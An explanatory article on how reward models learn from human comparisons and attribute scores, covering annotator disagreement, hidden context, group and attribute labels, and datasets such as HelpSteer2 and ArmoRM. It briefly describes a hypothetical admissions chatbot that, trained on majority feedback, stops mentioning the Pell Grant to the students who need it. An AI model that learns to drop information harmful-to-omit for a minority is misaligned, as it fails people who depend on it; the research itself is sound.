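# Labelling human preferences by attribute for reward models: what it captures, what it costs and what it misses

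## Reward models, disagreement among people, and labels that explain it

A reward model scores an AI system's responses, and it learns to do so from human judgments about which responses are better. Developers of language models (systems that write text in reply to a prompt) use the scores to train a system towards responses that people like, or to select the best of several drafts. Most of the judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator (a person who labels data) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one without recording a reason. Annotators look for different things, and a single reward model trained on all their choices averages over these differences. One remedy is to also record scores for named qualities of each response, facts about the annotator, or the standard the annotator used.

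The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current edition is from September 2026, describes it as one stage in a longer training process. A newer stage trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use human comparisons for style and for "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", where people probably also disagree most.

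### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine responses to a prompt, and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of the next word, and had the model output a single number instead. They trained it so that the response the annotator had ranked higher tended to receive the higher number. They later trained InstructGPT to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

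The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose response a scores 2 and response b scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose a in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

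During training, each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the gap between the two scores is 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other one. Minimising the average penalty moves the gap towards the value that reproduces the observed share of choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged.

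### Disagreement that averaging hides

The formula contains only one r, so it treats all annotators as sharing it, which is a problem when they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which several annotators judged the same pair of responses and reached opposite conclusions. In one case, the prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The first response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

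If half of the annotators choose the short answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the pooled share is 50%, which describes neither group. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap in favour of the short answer is +2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second, but the best single reward model has a gap of zero, as if everyone were indifferent. If the first group instead makes up 80% of the annotators, the pooled share is 74%, the fitted gap is about 1.0, and a system trained on that score will learn to write short answers for everybody.

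Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, in which something that affected the judgment never reaches the reward model. They give the example of an invented chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customer feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when the population is a mixture of such groups, a single Bradley–Terry reward model has an error that no increase in model capacity can remove.

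People also disagree because they misread, tire or click the wrong button. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) allows for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however large the gap between the options. Close calls also produce disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts, and the researchers agreed with their own hired annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, against 25% by chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that errors are concentrated where the preference is slight. When people give ratings instead of choices, they use the scale differently, so one person's 70 is another's 85. *PEBS* (2026) treats this as a matter of calibration, separate from taste, and warns that pooling the ratings fits the model to an average that matches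 no individual annotator.

The standard method does not separate these causes. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), it treats differing feedback as a noisy estimate of one true preference. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that gives each annotator a reliability number β and replaces the gap r(a) − r(b) with β(r(a) − r(b)). A careless annotator has a β near zero and chooses almost at random. This refinement does not help with the necklace readers, because a positive β can weaken or strengthen a preference for short answers but never reverse it. A negative β would also reverse all of the person's other preferences, including the one for true statements over false ones.

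Telling preference heterogeneity (lasting differences between people or groups in which response they prefer) from noise takes more than one judgment per person. The two groups above produce a 50% split, but so would a population in which everyone tosses a coin. Two annotators drawn at random agree half the time in both cases, so inter-annotator agreement cannot distinguish them. But if the same person judges a second, similar pair, a coin-tosser repeats the earlier choice 50% of the time, while a member of either group repeats it 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Dropping annotators' identities from a dataset therefore removes the evidence needed to tell the two populations apart.

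Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair of responses. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found opposed choices in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes, allowing several for each pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and outright errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. These figures support their view that disagreement comes more from taste than from carelessness, but the researchers judged the causes themselves from the texts and agreed with one another only moderately. They also classified each pair separately, so the results don't show whether someone who preferred a short answer once would prefer one again later.

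Ouyang and colleagues divided the InstructGPT annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop shows that the reward models were not tied to particular individuals. It is weak evidence that annotators share the same tastes, because if every group mixes people with different tastes, the left-out group will resemble the other four. The annotators had also passed a screening test before they started.

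In practice, a reward model may score one response well above the other when people disagree about which is better, instead of scoring them about equally. Developers often reduce a split vote to its majority before training, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes as standard, so a three-to-two vote is recorded as a plain win. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models scored disputed pairs with about as large a gap as pairs on which everyone agreed, even when all the individual votes were kept. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) had already listed as one of the field's untested presumptions that one model can represent many users, and asked whether developers were treating disagreement as noise or as a signal.

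### Three kinds of added label

Anyone who treats disagreement as a signal has to record something that explains it. The explanation can lie in the response, the person, or the purpose of the answer, and the necklace comparison could have a label for each.

An attribute label is a score or choice for one named quality of a response. An annotator might give both necklace answers 4 out of 5 for correctness, then give the long one 1 and the short one 4 for brevity. These labels show that the annotator was choosing between two answers they rated equally correct but that differed in length. Such labels predate the debate about heterogeneity. The InstructGPT contractors rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or expressed a moral judgment. Ouyang and colleagues used these answers to evaluate their systems but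 trained the reward model only on the contractors' rankings of responses.

A profile label records an annotator's age, country, political view, or answer in a survey about values. With such labels, the record of the necklace pair would show that a 24-year-old in Chile chose the short answer and a 61-year-old in Germany chose the long one. The best-known collection with profile labels is PRISM, which has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as evidence that such preferences are subjective and depend on context.

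A stated criterion is text in the prompt, or in the system's standing instructions, that specifies which standard to judge by or whom to judge for. If the prompt includes "The reader is standing in a shop and has a few seconds", the 53-word answer is better for almost everybody, including people who normally like detail. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a problem that arises when this information is missing. Annotators judged one part of a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic for helpfulness and another part for harmlessness. When a developer merges the two parts, the reward model is trained on opposite verdicts on similar responses, with nothing in the data to explain the difference.

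### What the labels assume

Attribute labels can resolve disagreement between groups only if the groups differ mainly in how they weigh qualities that somebody can name before collecting the data. As a formula:

r_g = Σ_k w_gk s_k

Here g is a group of people and k is an attribute on the list. The score s_k measures how much of attribute k a response has, and the weight w_gk measures how much group g cares about that attribute. A negative weight means that the group dislikes it. Σ_k means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. The total, r_g, is the reward of the response for group g, and it replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula. A multi-attribute reward model works in roughly this way, predicting one score per attribute and then combining the scores with weights. If the list is the same for every prompt and every person, it is called a fixed attribute set.

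With the scores above, the necklace answers tie on correctness and differ by three points on brevity. A weight of 0.73 on brevity produces a gap of 2.2, which gives the first group's 90%, and a weight of −0.73 gives the second group's 10%. The same weights can then predict each group's choices on a new prompt without either group having to judge the new pair. Suppose the short answer is now partly wrong and scores 1 for correctness against 4 for the long one, while brevity stays at 4 against 1, and both groups give correctness a weight of 1. The gap becomes −0.8 for the first group, who will choose the short answer about 31% of the time, and −5.2 for the second, who will almost never choose it. Both groups use the same scores, so each needs only a few weights of its own.

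Researchers who don't use named attributes often use the same mathematical form for preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) multiplies features of the response, which are the same for everyone, by a set of weights for each type of person. Those features are numbers that a language model computes internally. Attribute labelling replaces them with named attributes such as "correctness", which makes the weights readable, but someone has to choose the attributes.

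Attribute labels alone don't show how much each person values an attribute. Suppose half of annotators choose the shorter answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. If a developer scores ten thousand pairs for brevity and fits one set of weights to the pooled choices, the two groups cancel out and the weight on brevity comes to zero, as if nobody cared about length. To separate the groups, the developer needs profile labels, such as age, or several judgments from each identifiable person. Profile labels help only as far as they predict preferences. If 60% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones belong to the group that likes short answers, younger annotators choose the short answer 58% of the time and older ones 42%, so knowing someone's age recovers little of the difference between the two groups.

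The formula depends on two more assumptions. The first is that groups agree on how correct or polite a response is and differ only in how much each attribute matters to them, because the score s_k does not vary with g. The second is that the weight w_gk is the same for every prompt, although a person who wants two sentences about necklaces may want two pages about a tenancy contract. A stated criterion can supply this missing context if someone writes it down.

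Critics of attribute labelling object to its cost and to the limits of a fixed attribute set. Shen and colleagues write that fine-grained labels make data collection considerably more expensive, so existing datasets cover only a handful of predefined attributes. They add that many of these datasets use a language model as the judge and so may not represent human values faithfully, and they call writing criteria for prompts labour-intensive. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, also describe human attribute labels as expensive and hard to scale, and say that labels from a GPT model, the cheaper substitute, can introduce biases. Both groups were introducing methods that extract several dimensions of preference from comparisons without attribute labels, so their objections are also arguments for their own methods.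 The expense can be measured, but it is harder to test whether a predefined list leaves out part of what people value, because the dataset records only the attributes on the list.

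## Mathematical results on what a group or attribute label adds

### The value of a label in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, measures the uncertainty of a choice in bits. If one of two responses wins with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50/50 choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice whose outcome is certain has none. In the necklace example, with its 90% and 10% groups, the best prediction a model can make without the group label is 50%, which leaves 1 bit. With the label, it can predict 90% or 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits. The label therefore removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty per comparison.

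A label's value falls quickly as it becomes less predictive. Knowing an annotator's age, which moved the prediction only to 58% or 42%, reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.98. That reduction of about 0.02 bits is less than a twentieth of what the group label provides. For small differences between groups, a label's value grows roughly with the square of the difference, so halving the difference cuts the value to about a quarter.

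An attribute label such as a brevity score describes the response, which the reward model already reads. If the text determines the score, the score adds no information for a model with unlimited data. With limited data it can still help a great deal, because a few dozen judged pairs may be enough to estimate how a group weights the attributes but not to train a reward model from scratch. An annotator's score may also carry information about the annotator, as when one person rates the long necklace answer as thorough and another rates it as padded.

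### A lower bound on the error without the group

Shen and colleagues proved their result about irreducible error for a population of K groups, each with its own reward function and its own Bradley–Terry probabilities. They assume diversity, meaning that for every prompt each group contributes at least a share ρ of the judgments, where ρ is greater than zero. Let L(r) be the average training penalty of a single reward function r, in natural logarithms. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the bound

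L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_x[Var_k(p̄_k)] + H

Here p̄_k is the probability that group k prefers the first response, averaged over the pairs of responses that a language model produces for prompt x. Var_k is the variance of these probabilities across the groups, weighting each group equally, and E_x averages over prompts. H is the uncertainty that remains within the groups. The right-hand side does not contain r, so it is a lower bound for every reward function.

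The proof has five steps:

1. Write the penalty as an average over the groups, weighted by their shares.
2. Split each group's penalty into the uncertainty of its own choices, which adds up to H, and the extra penalty for predicting a probability q when the true one is p. This extra penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Average the probabilities over response pairs before computing the divergence. The divergence is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality this step can only make it smaller.
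4. Apply Pinsker's inequality, by which the divergence between p and q is at least 2(p − q)².
5. Replace every group's share with the minimum ρ. The average squared distance from K numbers to any single number q is at least their variance, which produces the variance term.

For the necklace pair, K is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.16, so a single reward function's loss must exceed H by at least 0.32. The actual excess is 0.37 in natural-logarithm units, equal to the 0.53 bits given above.

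The averaging in step 3 can make the bound useless, though. Shen and colleagues assume that both responses are independent draws from the same language model, so their order is arbitrary and every group prefers the first response half of the time on average. All the p̄_k then equal 0.5 and the variance term is zero, however much the groups disagree. Skipping step 3 and applying Pinsker's inequality to each pair separately fixes this. The bound then contains the variance across groups for each pair, averaged over pairs, and the necklace pair contributes 0.16 in either order.

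The error is irreducible only in comparison with a model that is given the judge's group. A single reward function with a gap of zero predicts 50% for the necklace pair, which matches the pooled choices, and no larger model can improve on it without information about who is judging. Even a model with two reward functions, one for each group, predicts 50% if it has no information about which to use. The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula for the single model, so the theorem applies to any method that assigns one probability to each pair. The error it measures therefore comes from the missing label rather than the formula.

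### Pooled choices that fit no single reward function

The Bradley–Terry formula can also fail to reproduce the pooled choices themselves. For example, suppose two groups of equal size judge three responses, A, B and C. Group 1 gives them rewards of 4, 0 and 0, so it strongly prefers A and is indifferent between B and C. Group 2 gives them rewards of 0, 0 and −4, so it strongly dislikes C and is indifferent between A and B.

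| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled choices | Best single Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98% | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| B over C | 50% | 98% | 74% | 79% |
| A over C | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

A share of 74% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05. If A is 1.05 above B and B is 1.05 above C, then A is 2.1 above C, and the formula predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best single fit overstates the first two shares and still understates the third, but by less.

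*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that such mixtures exist. The proof uses the fact that, under a single Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as the probabilities of preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. In the example, the two products are 0.010 and 0.066. A developer can compare these products using anonymous data, but a mismatch doesn't prove that there are groups, since one person with inconsistent tastes could also cause it.

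In this example, the misfit loses about 0.02 bits per comparison, while the group label would add about 0.17. A model that predicts the winner of each pair directly, without scoring each response, would remove the misfit but would still be missing the 0.17 bits from the group label.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Training returns a reward function even when no such function fits the preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how that function ranks the responses. They write a person's valuation as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, which can be the annotator's identity, the criterion in use or a momentary lapse. For a given z, the person always picks the response with the higher value, so all apparent randomness in the choices comes from z.

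Their Theorem 3.1 connects the result to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. For a reward model, the equivalent is the share of comparisons a response wins against randomly chosen alternatives. If every pair appears equally often, the learned scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. This is because the training penalty is lowest when each response's predicted winning shares add up to the same total as its observed ones. In the table above, the predicted shares for A are 79% and 93% and the observed shares are 74% and 98%, and both pairs add up to 172%.

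This order can differ from the order by average benefit. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, but B beats C in 90%. B therefore wins 65% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the reward model gives B the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects such cases to a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The paper also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig to the comparison with voting: an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast number of responses and changes while developers collect the data.

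The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using estimates of how much each group of respondents valued each answer. With those estimates held fixed, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. Collecting more comparisons with the same selection of alternatives, even an unlimited number, would not remove this dependence.

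Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured what happens when the missing information is the criterion used to judge the answers. At first, merging Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data caused few problems, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke a harmful answer, and a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. A label adds nothing if the prompt already contains the same information. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

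They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into producing harmful content. A model trained only on helpfulness judgments scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on the merged data. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy against 68.2% for the merged model.

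The researchers undid part of the damage without the missing label. They trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of the range. Responses that were helpful but harmful had a wide range, so this rule penalised them. In one version, the rate of preferring the harmful response fell to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The relabelling made the hidden context more severe than in the original data, so these figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of how large its effect usually is.

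### Why anonymous choices cannot reveal the average

A developer might want to train a system on the average of people's rewards, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context cannot always be used to determine which response has the higher average. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but the average value of B is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second.

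Shirali and colleagues extend this result to every preference formula in which probabilities change continuously with the reward gap, including Bradley–Terry. One of their proofs concentrates the preference for one answer in a small share of people. Under Bradley–Terry, if everyone values B one point above A, 73% choose B. If instead 1% of people value B 100 points above A and the other 99% are indifferent, the average gap is still one point, but only 50.5% choose B. As the 1% shrinks and its preference grows more extreme, the share choosing B approaches 50%, whatever the average gap is.

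Group labels solve the problem only if choice frequencies reveal how strongly people feel. They do under the Bradley–Terry model, where a group that chooses B 90% of the time must have a gap of 2.2 between its values for B and A. But in the example with values of 3 and −1, each person always chooses the response they value more. A group label would show that in both populations one half always picks B and the other half always picks A, which leaves the averages unknown. Similarly, a family income label for the college chatbot can show that poorer students want to read about the Pell Grant, but not how much they lose without it. Ratings can supply this information, since a least-squares fit to them recovers the average if people use the rating scale in the same way.

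Even a developer who knew each group's rewards would have to decide how to combine them. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average because comparisons leave each group's zero point undefined. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off, so maximising the worst-off group's reward has no stable answer. A weighted sum still ranks responses the same way after such a shift. This also holds for unequal weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

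### What linked judgments recover

Datasets can carry useful information about annotators without recording their traits. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine three properties of a comparison: the overall direction of preference, the amount of persistent disagreement, and the share of people who would choose neither response if allowed. They prove that anonymous either/or choices determine only the overall direction. Repeated judgments by the same annotator determine the amount of persistent disagreement, and an option to abstain determines the share who prefer neither. They checked the theory on synthetic data built to match its assumptions.

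An annotator from the necklace population who judges the same pair twice chooses the short answer both times with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. If the two choices were unrelated, the probability would be 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance of the two choices. It would be zero if every annotator chose by tossing a coin.

It is also the variance across the two groups in the bound by Shen and colleagues. By Pinsker's inequality, a label that perfectly identified each annotator's group must then add at least 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.46 bits. A developer who asks some annotators to judge the same pair twice can estimate what a perfect label would add before deciding which personal questions to ask. If age then adds only 0.02 bits, most of the lasting disagreement has some other source. Annotators who remember their first answer will inflate the estimate.

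Shirali and colleagues use linked judgments to correct the training itself. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their correction needs pairs of judgments from the same person, which may concern different prompts:

1. Train an auxiliary model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two given choices.
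2. Ask the auxiliary model about the same comparison twice. This gives the covariance described above, without anyone having judged the same pair twice.
3. Convert the covariance into an estimate of how much the reward gap varies between people.
4. Use this variance to adjust the probability that DPO assigns to each choice, so that training moves closer to the average reward.

The last two steps rely on an approximation that is accurate when people's gaps are close to the average. For the necklace pair, it gives a variance of about 2.6 for the gap, but the true value is 4.8. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user, but not on human judgments. Standard DPO favoured responses that lay between the ones with the highest average reward, and the corrected version moved towards the ones with the highest average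 reward.

Their larger experiment required far more information. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B on the Anthropic prompts and responses, with simulated choices from three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. For each pair, they repeatedly drew a choice from each type until all three agreed, then trained on that choice. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. These gains show what labels from every type can add, but they are little evidence of how well the correction that needs less information works.

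Training on unanimous choices works because, if each type chooses independently, the odds that they all choose B rather than all choose A equal the product of their separate odds. Under Bradley–Terry, this product depends only on the sum of their reward gaps. However, this method discards every disagreement, which would be 82% of the paired judgments from the two necklace groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style training objective guaranteed to find the best policy from such data must ignore disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding this data, but it requires knowing each annotator's type and storing several models.

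### An attribute missing from the list

All of these results concern information about the annotator. A multi-attribute reward model can have perfect group labels and still fail, because it sees only the differences on its list. For two responses a and b, the gap it predicts for group g is

r_g(a) − r_g(b) = Σ_k w_gk (s_k(a) − s_k(b))

Suppose responses a and b tie on every listed attribute. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the model predicts 50% for every group, whatever the weights are. Suppose also that a scores one point higher than b on an unlisted attribute, such as warmth, to which one group gives a weight of +1 and another a weight of −1. The first group chooses a 73% of the time and the second 27%. Omitting warmth raises the model's expected log loss by 0.16 bits per comparison. More labels for the listed attributes would make the scores and weights more accurate but would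 not change the prediction, because each weight would still multiply a difference of zero.

A model can do worse than a coin toss if a listed attribute usually accompanies one that is missing from the list. Suppose every extra point of length in the training data comes with an extra point of warmth, and a group gives warmth a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. A model that lists length but not warmth will give length a weight of 1 and predict the training data correctly. If the group then compares a long, cold answer with a short, warm one, and the two differ by one point on each attribute, the model will predict that 73% choose the long answer, but only 27% will.

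A reward model that reads the full text and knows the group, but has no list of attributes, could learn the preference for warmth from enough comparisons. A fixed list reduces the number of comparisons needed but limits what the model can learn. Developers can check for missing attributes by looking at pairs that tie on every listed attribute. If one group chooses the same side 73% of the time, something is missing from the list. This check requires both overall choices and attribute scores. It also requires group labels or linked judgments, because opposite tastes can cancel out in the pooled choices.

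## Annotation projects in which people score listed attributes

A multi-attribute reward model needs attribute scores for thousands of responses, and several research teams have paid people to supply them. One well-documented example is *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset that the chip maker NVIDIA released in 2024. Annotators scored responses on five attributes, and the researchers trained reward models on the scores. They excluded about half of all annotations to raise agreement (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The resulting dataset has detailed information about how responses differ, but very little about how people differ in scoring them.

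### Two responses, five scores

The attributes come from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for which about 200 annotators scored 37,120 responses for overall helpfulness and for four qualities that the researchers expected to explain it. They chose correctness and coherence because they considered both critical to users' trust, complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because longer responses often contain more relevant information. They left out creativity and humour, which the Open Assistant dataset had recorded, because these can be out of place in formal business writing. They described their list as "not exhaustive" and noted that the factors behind helpfulness may vary between uses.

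HelpSteer2 keeps the same five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response.
- Correctness covers factual accuracy and whether the response does everything the prompt asked for.
- Coherence is clarity and consistency.
- Complexity runs from language that children understand to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer to one that is very long for what the prompt requested.

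A high score on the first three means a better response. The complexity and verbosity scores only describe the response, so a 4 for verbosity doesn't show whether the annotator liked the length.

The annotation guidelines include a worked example. The prompt is a paragraph about a pop song, followed by the question whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The guidelines give these scores to two possible responses:

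| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both answers are fully correct, but the shorter one scores higher for helpfulness. An annotator who prefers full sentences learns from this example to score against that preference.

In HelpSteer, a single annotator rated each response on its own. In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, and each scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, which made the scores easier to compare. If the three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the response. On average, 3.41 annotators rated each response. NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, engaged about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States. The final dataset contains 21,362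 scored responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts.

### Turning the scores into a reward

The HelpSteer2 researchers trained a language model with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 70B, to read a prompt and a response and output five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared error

Σ_k (ŝ_k − s_k)²

where s_k is the annotators' score for attribute k and ŝ_k is the model's prediction. Predicting 3 for a response that annotators scored 1 costs 4, and predicting 2 costs 1. Unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, which have no fixed zero point, these predictions have a meaning of their own. A helpfulness prediction near 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard all responses below a chosen score.

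To rank responses, the developer still has to combine the five predictions into one reward. HelpSteer2 searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. With the scores in the table, "No" gets a reward of 7.6 and the full sentence gets 6.7.

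If the weight on verbosity were +0.4 instead, "No" would still get 7.6 but the full sentence would get 8.3. A developer could change the weights to suit a different reader without collecting new scores, but the HelpSteer2 researchers did not do this. RewardBench has one correct choice for each pair, so their search produced a single set of weights for everybody. When they used the reward model to train other models, they combined helpfulness, correctness and coherence and ignored the other two predictions.

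They also tested SteerLM, a training method that can serve different readers without a weighted sum. It gives the language model the attribute scores of each training response, so a user can later request particular scores, such as 1 for verbosity. In their tests, they again used one setting throughout, with 2 for complexity and verbosity and 4 for the other attributes.

The right weights may also depend on the question. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the prompt set the weights in a reward model they named ArmoRM. They built it in three steps:

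1. They took an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, kept its internal settings fixed, and fitted a layer on top that predicts 19 attribute scores. The training scores came from eight datasets, including HelpSteer. Each response has labels for only some of the 19 attributes, so the researchers ignored the missing ones when computing the error.
2. They found that most of the scores rose with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiples so that the adjusted scores no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.
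3. They trained a gating network, a small neural network that reads the prompt and outputs one weight per attribute. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. For this step, the researchers used ordinary pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula.

The reward for response y to prompt x is then

R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k(x) · (s_k(x, y) − λ_k s_verbosity(x, y))

where λ_k is the multiple from the second step. If a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, the gating network can put most of the weight on safety. For a maths problem, it can shift the weight to attributes related to helpfulness.

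ArmoRM's weight w_k(x) therefore varies with the prompt x but not with the group g. Two people who ask whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift get the same weights, even if one wants two sentences and the other a page. The length correction also applies to everyone. Because the weights cannot be negative, the model cannot directly represent a group that dislikes an attribute others value.

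ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, while the Bradley–Terry model its developers built it on scored 83.6. The developers also used additional training data, so the attributes may not account for the whole gain.

### Labels on parts of a response, and labels from a language model

A single correctness score for a long response doesn't show where the mistake is. Wu and colleagues (2023) addressed this with Fine-Grained RLHF, which they applied to long answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, marked sentences containing false or unverifiable claims, and noted information missing from the answer as a whole. The researchers trained one reward model for each type of fault and combined the three with weights. Changing the weights produced systems that wrote shorter or longer answers. One reader may welcome a detail that another marks as irrelevant,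 so these labels could also show which passages people disagree about.

Other developers replaced human annotators with a language model. UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues published in 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short rationale for each score. Many developers then converted these scores into ordinary comparisons. In one widely known version, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the response with the highest average score is the winner and a random one of the other three is the loser. The ArmoRM researchers object that this conversion gives a pair with scores of 1 and 5 the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3.

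The HelpSteer researchers found GPT-4's labels difficult to trust because its biases as a judge were unclear and nobody had checked the labels against human ones. UltraFeedback also has only one judge, so its scores contain no disagreement between people. The scores may help a reward model learn to recognise truthfulness in a text, but they cannot show which groups of people care about it most.

ArmoRM's developers kept helpfulness scores from HelpSteer's annotators and from GPT-4 as separate attributes because the judges had applied different rubrics. They thereby accepted in practice that a score s_k can depend on who assigns it, contrary to the assumption in the formula for group rewards.

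### How many qualities the scores measure

The HelpSteer2 researchers measured inter-annotator agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

| Attribute | Agreement at first collection | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
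|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Kappa is low for coherence partly because the scores vary so little. The average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, because the models that wrote most of the responses rarely produced incoherent text. When nearly every response gets the same score, annotators would often match by chance, and kappa corrects for this. It can therefore be low even when annotators rarely give very different scores.

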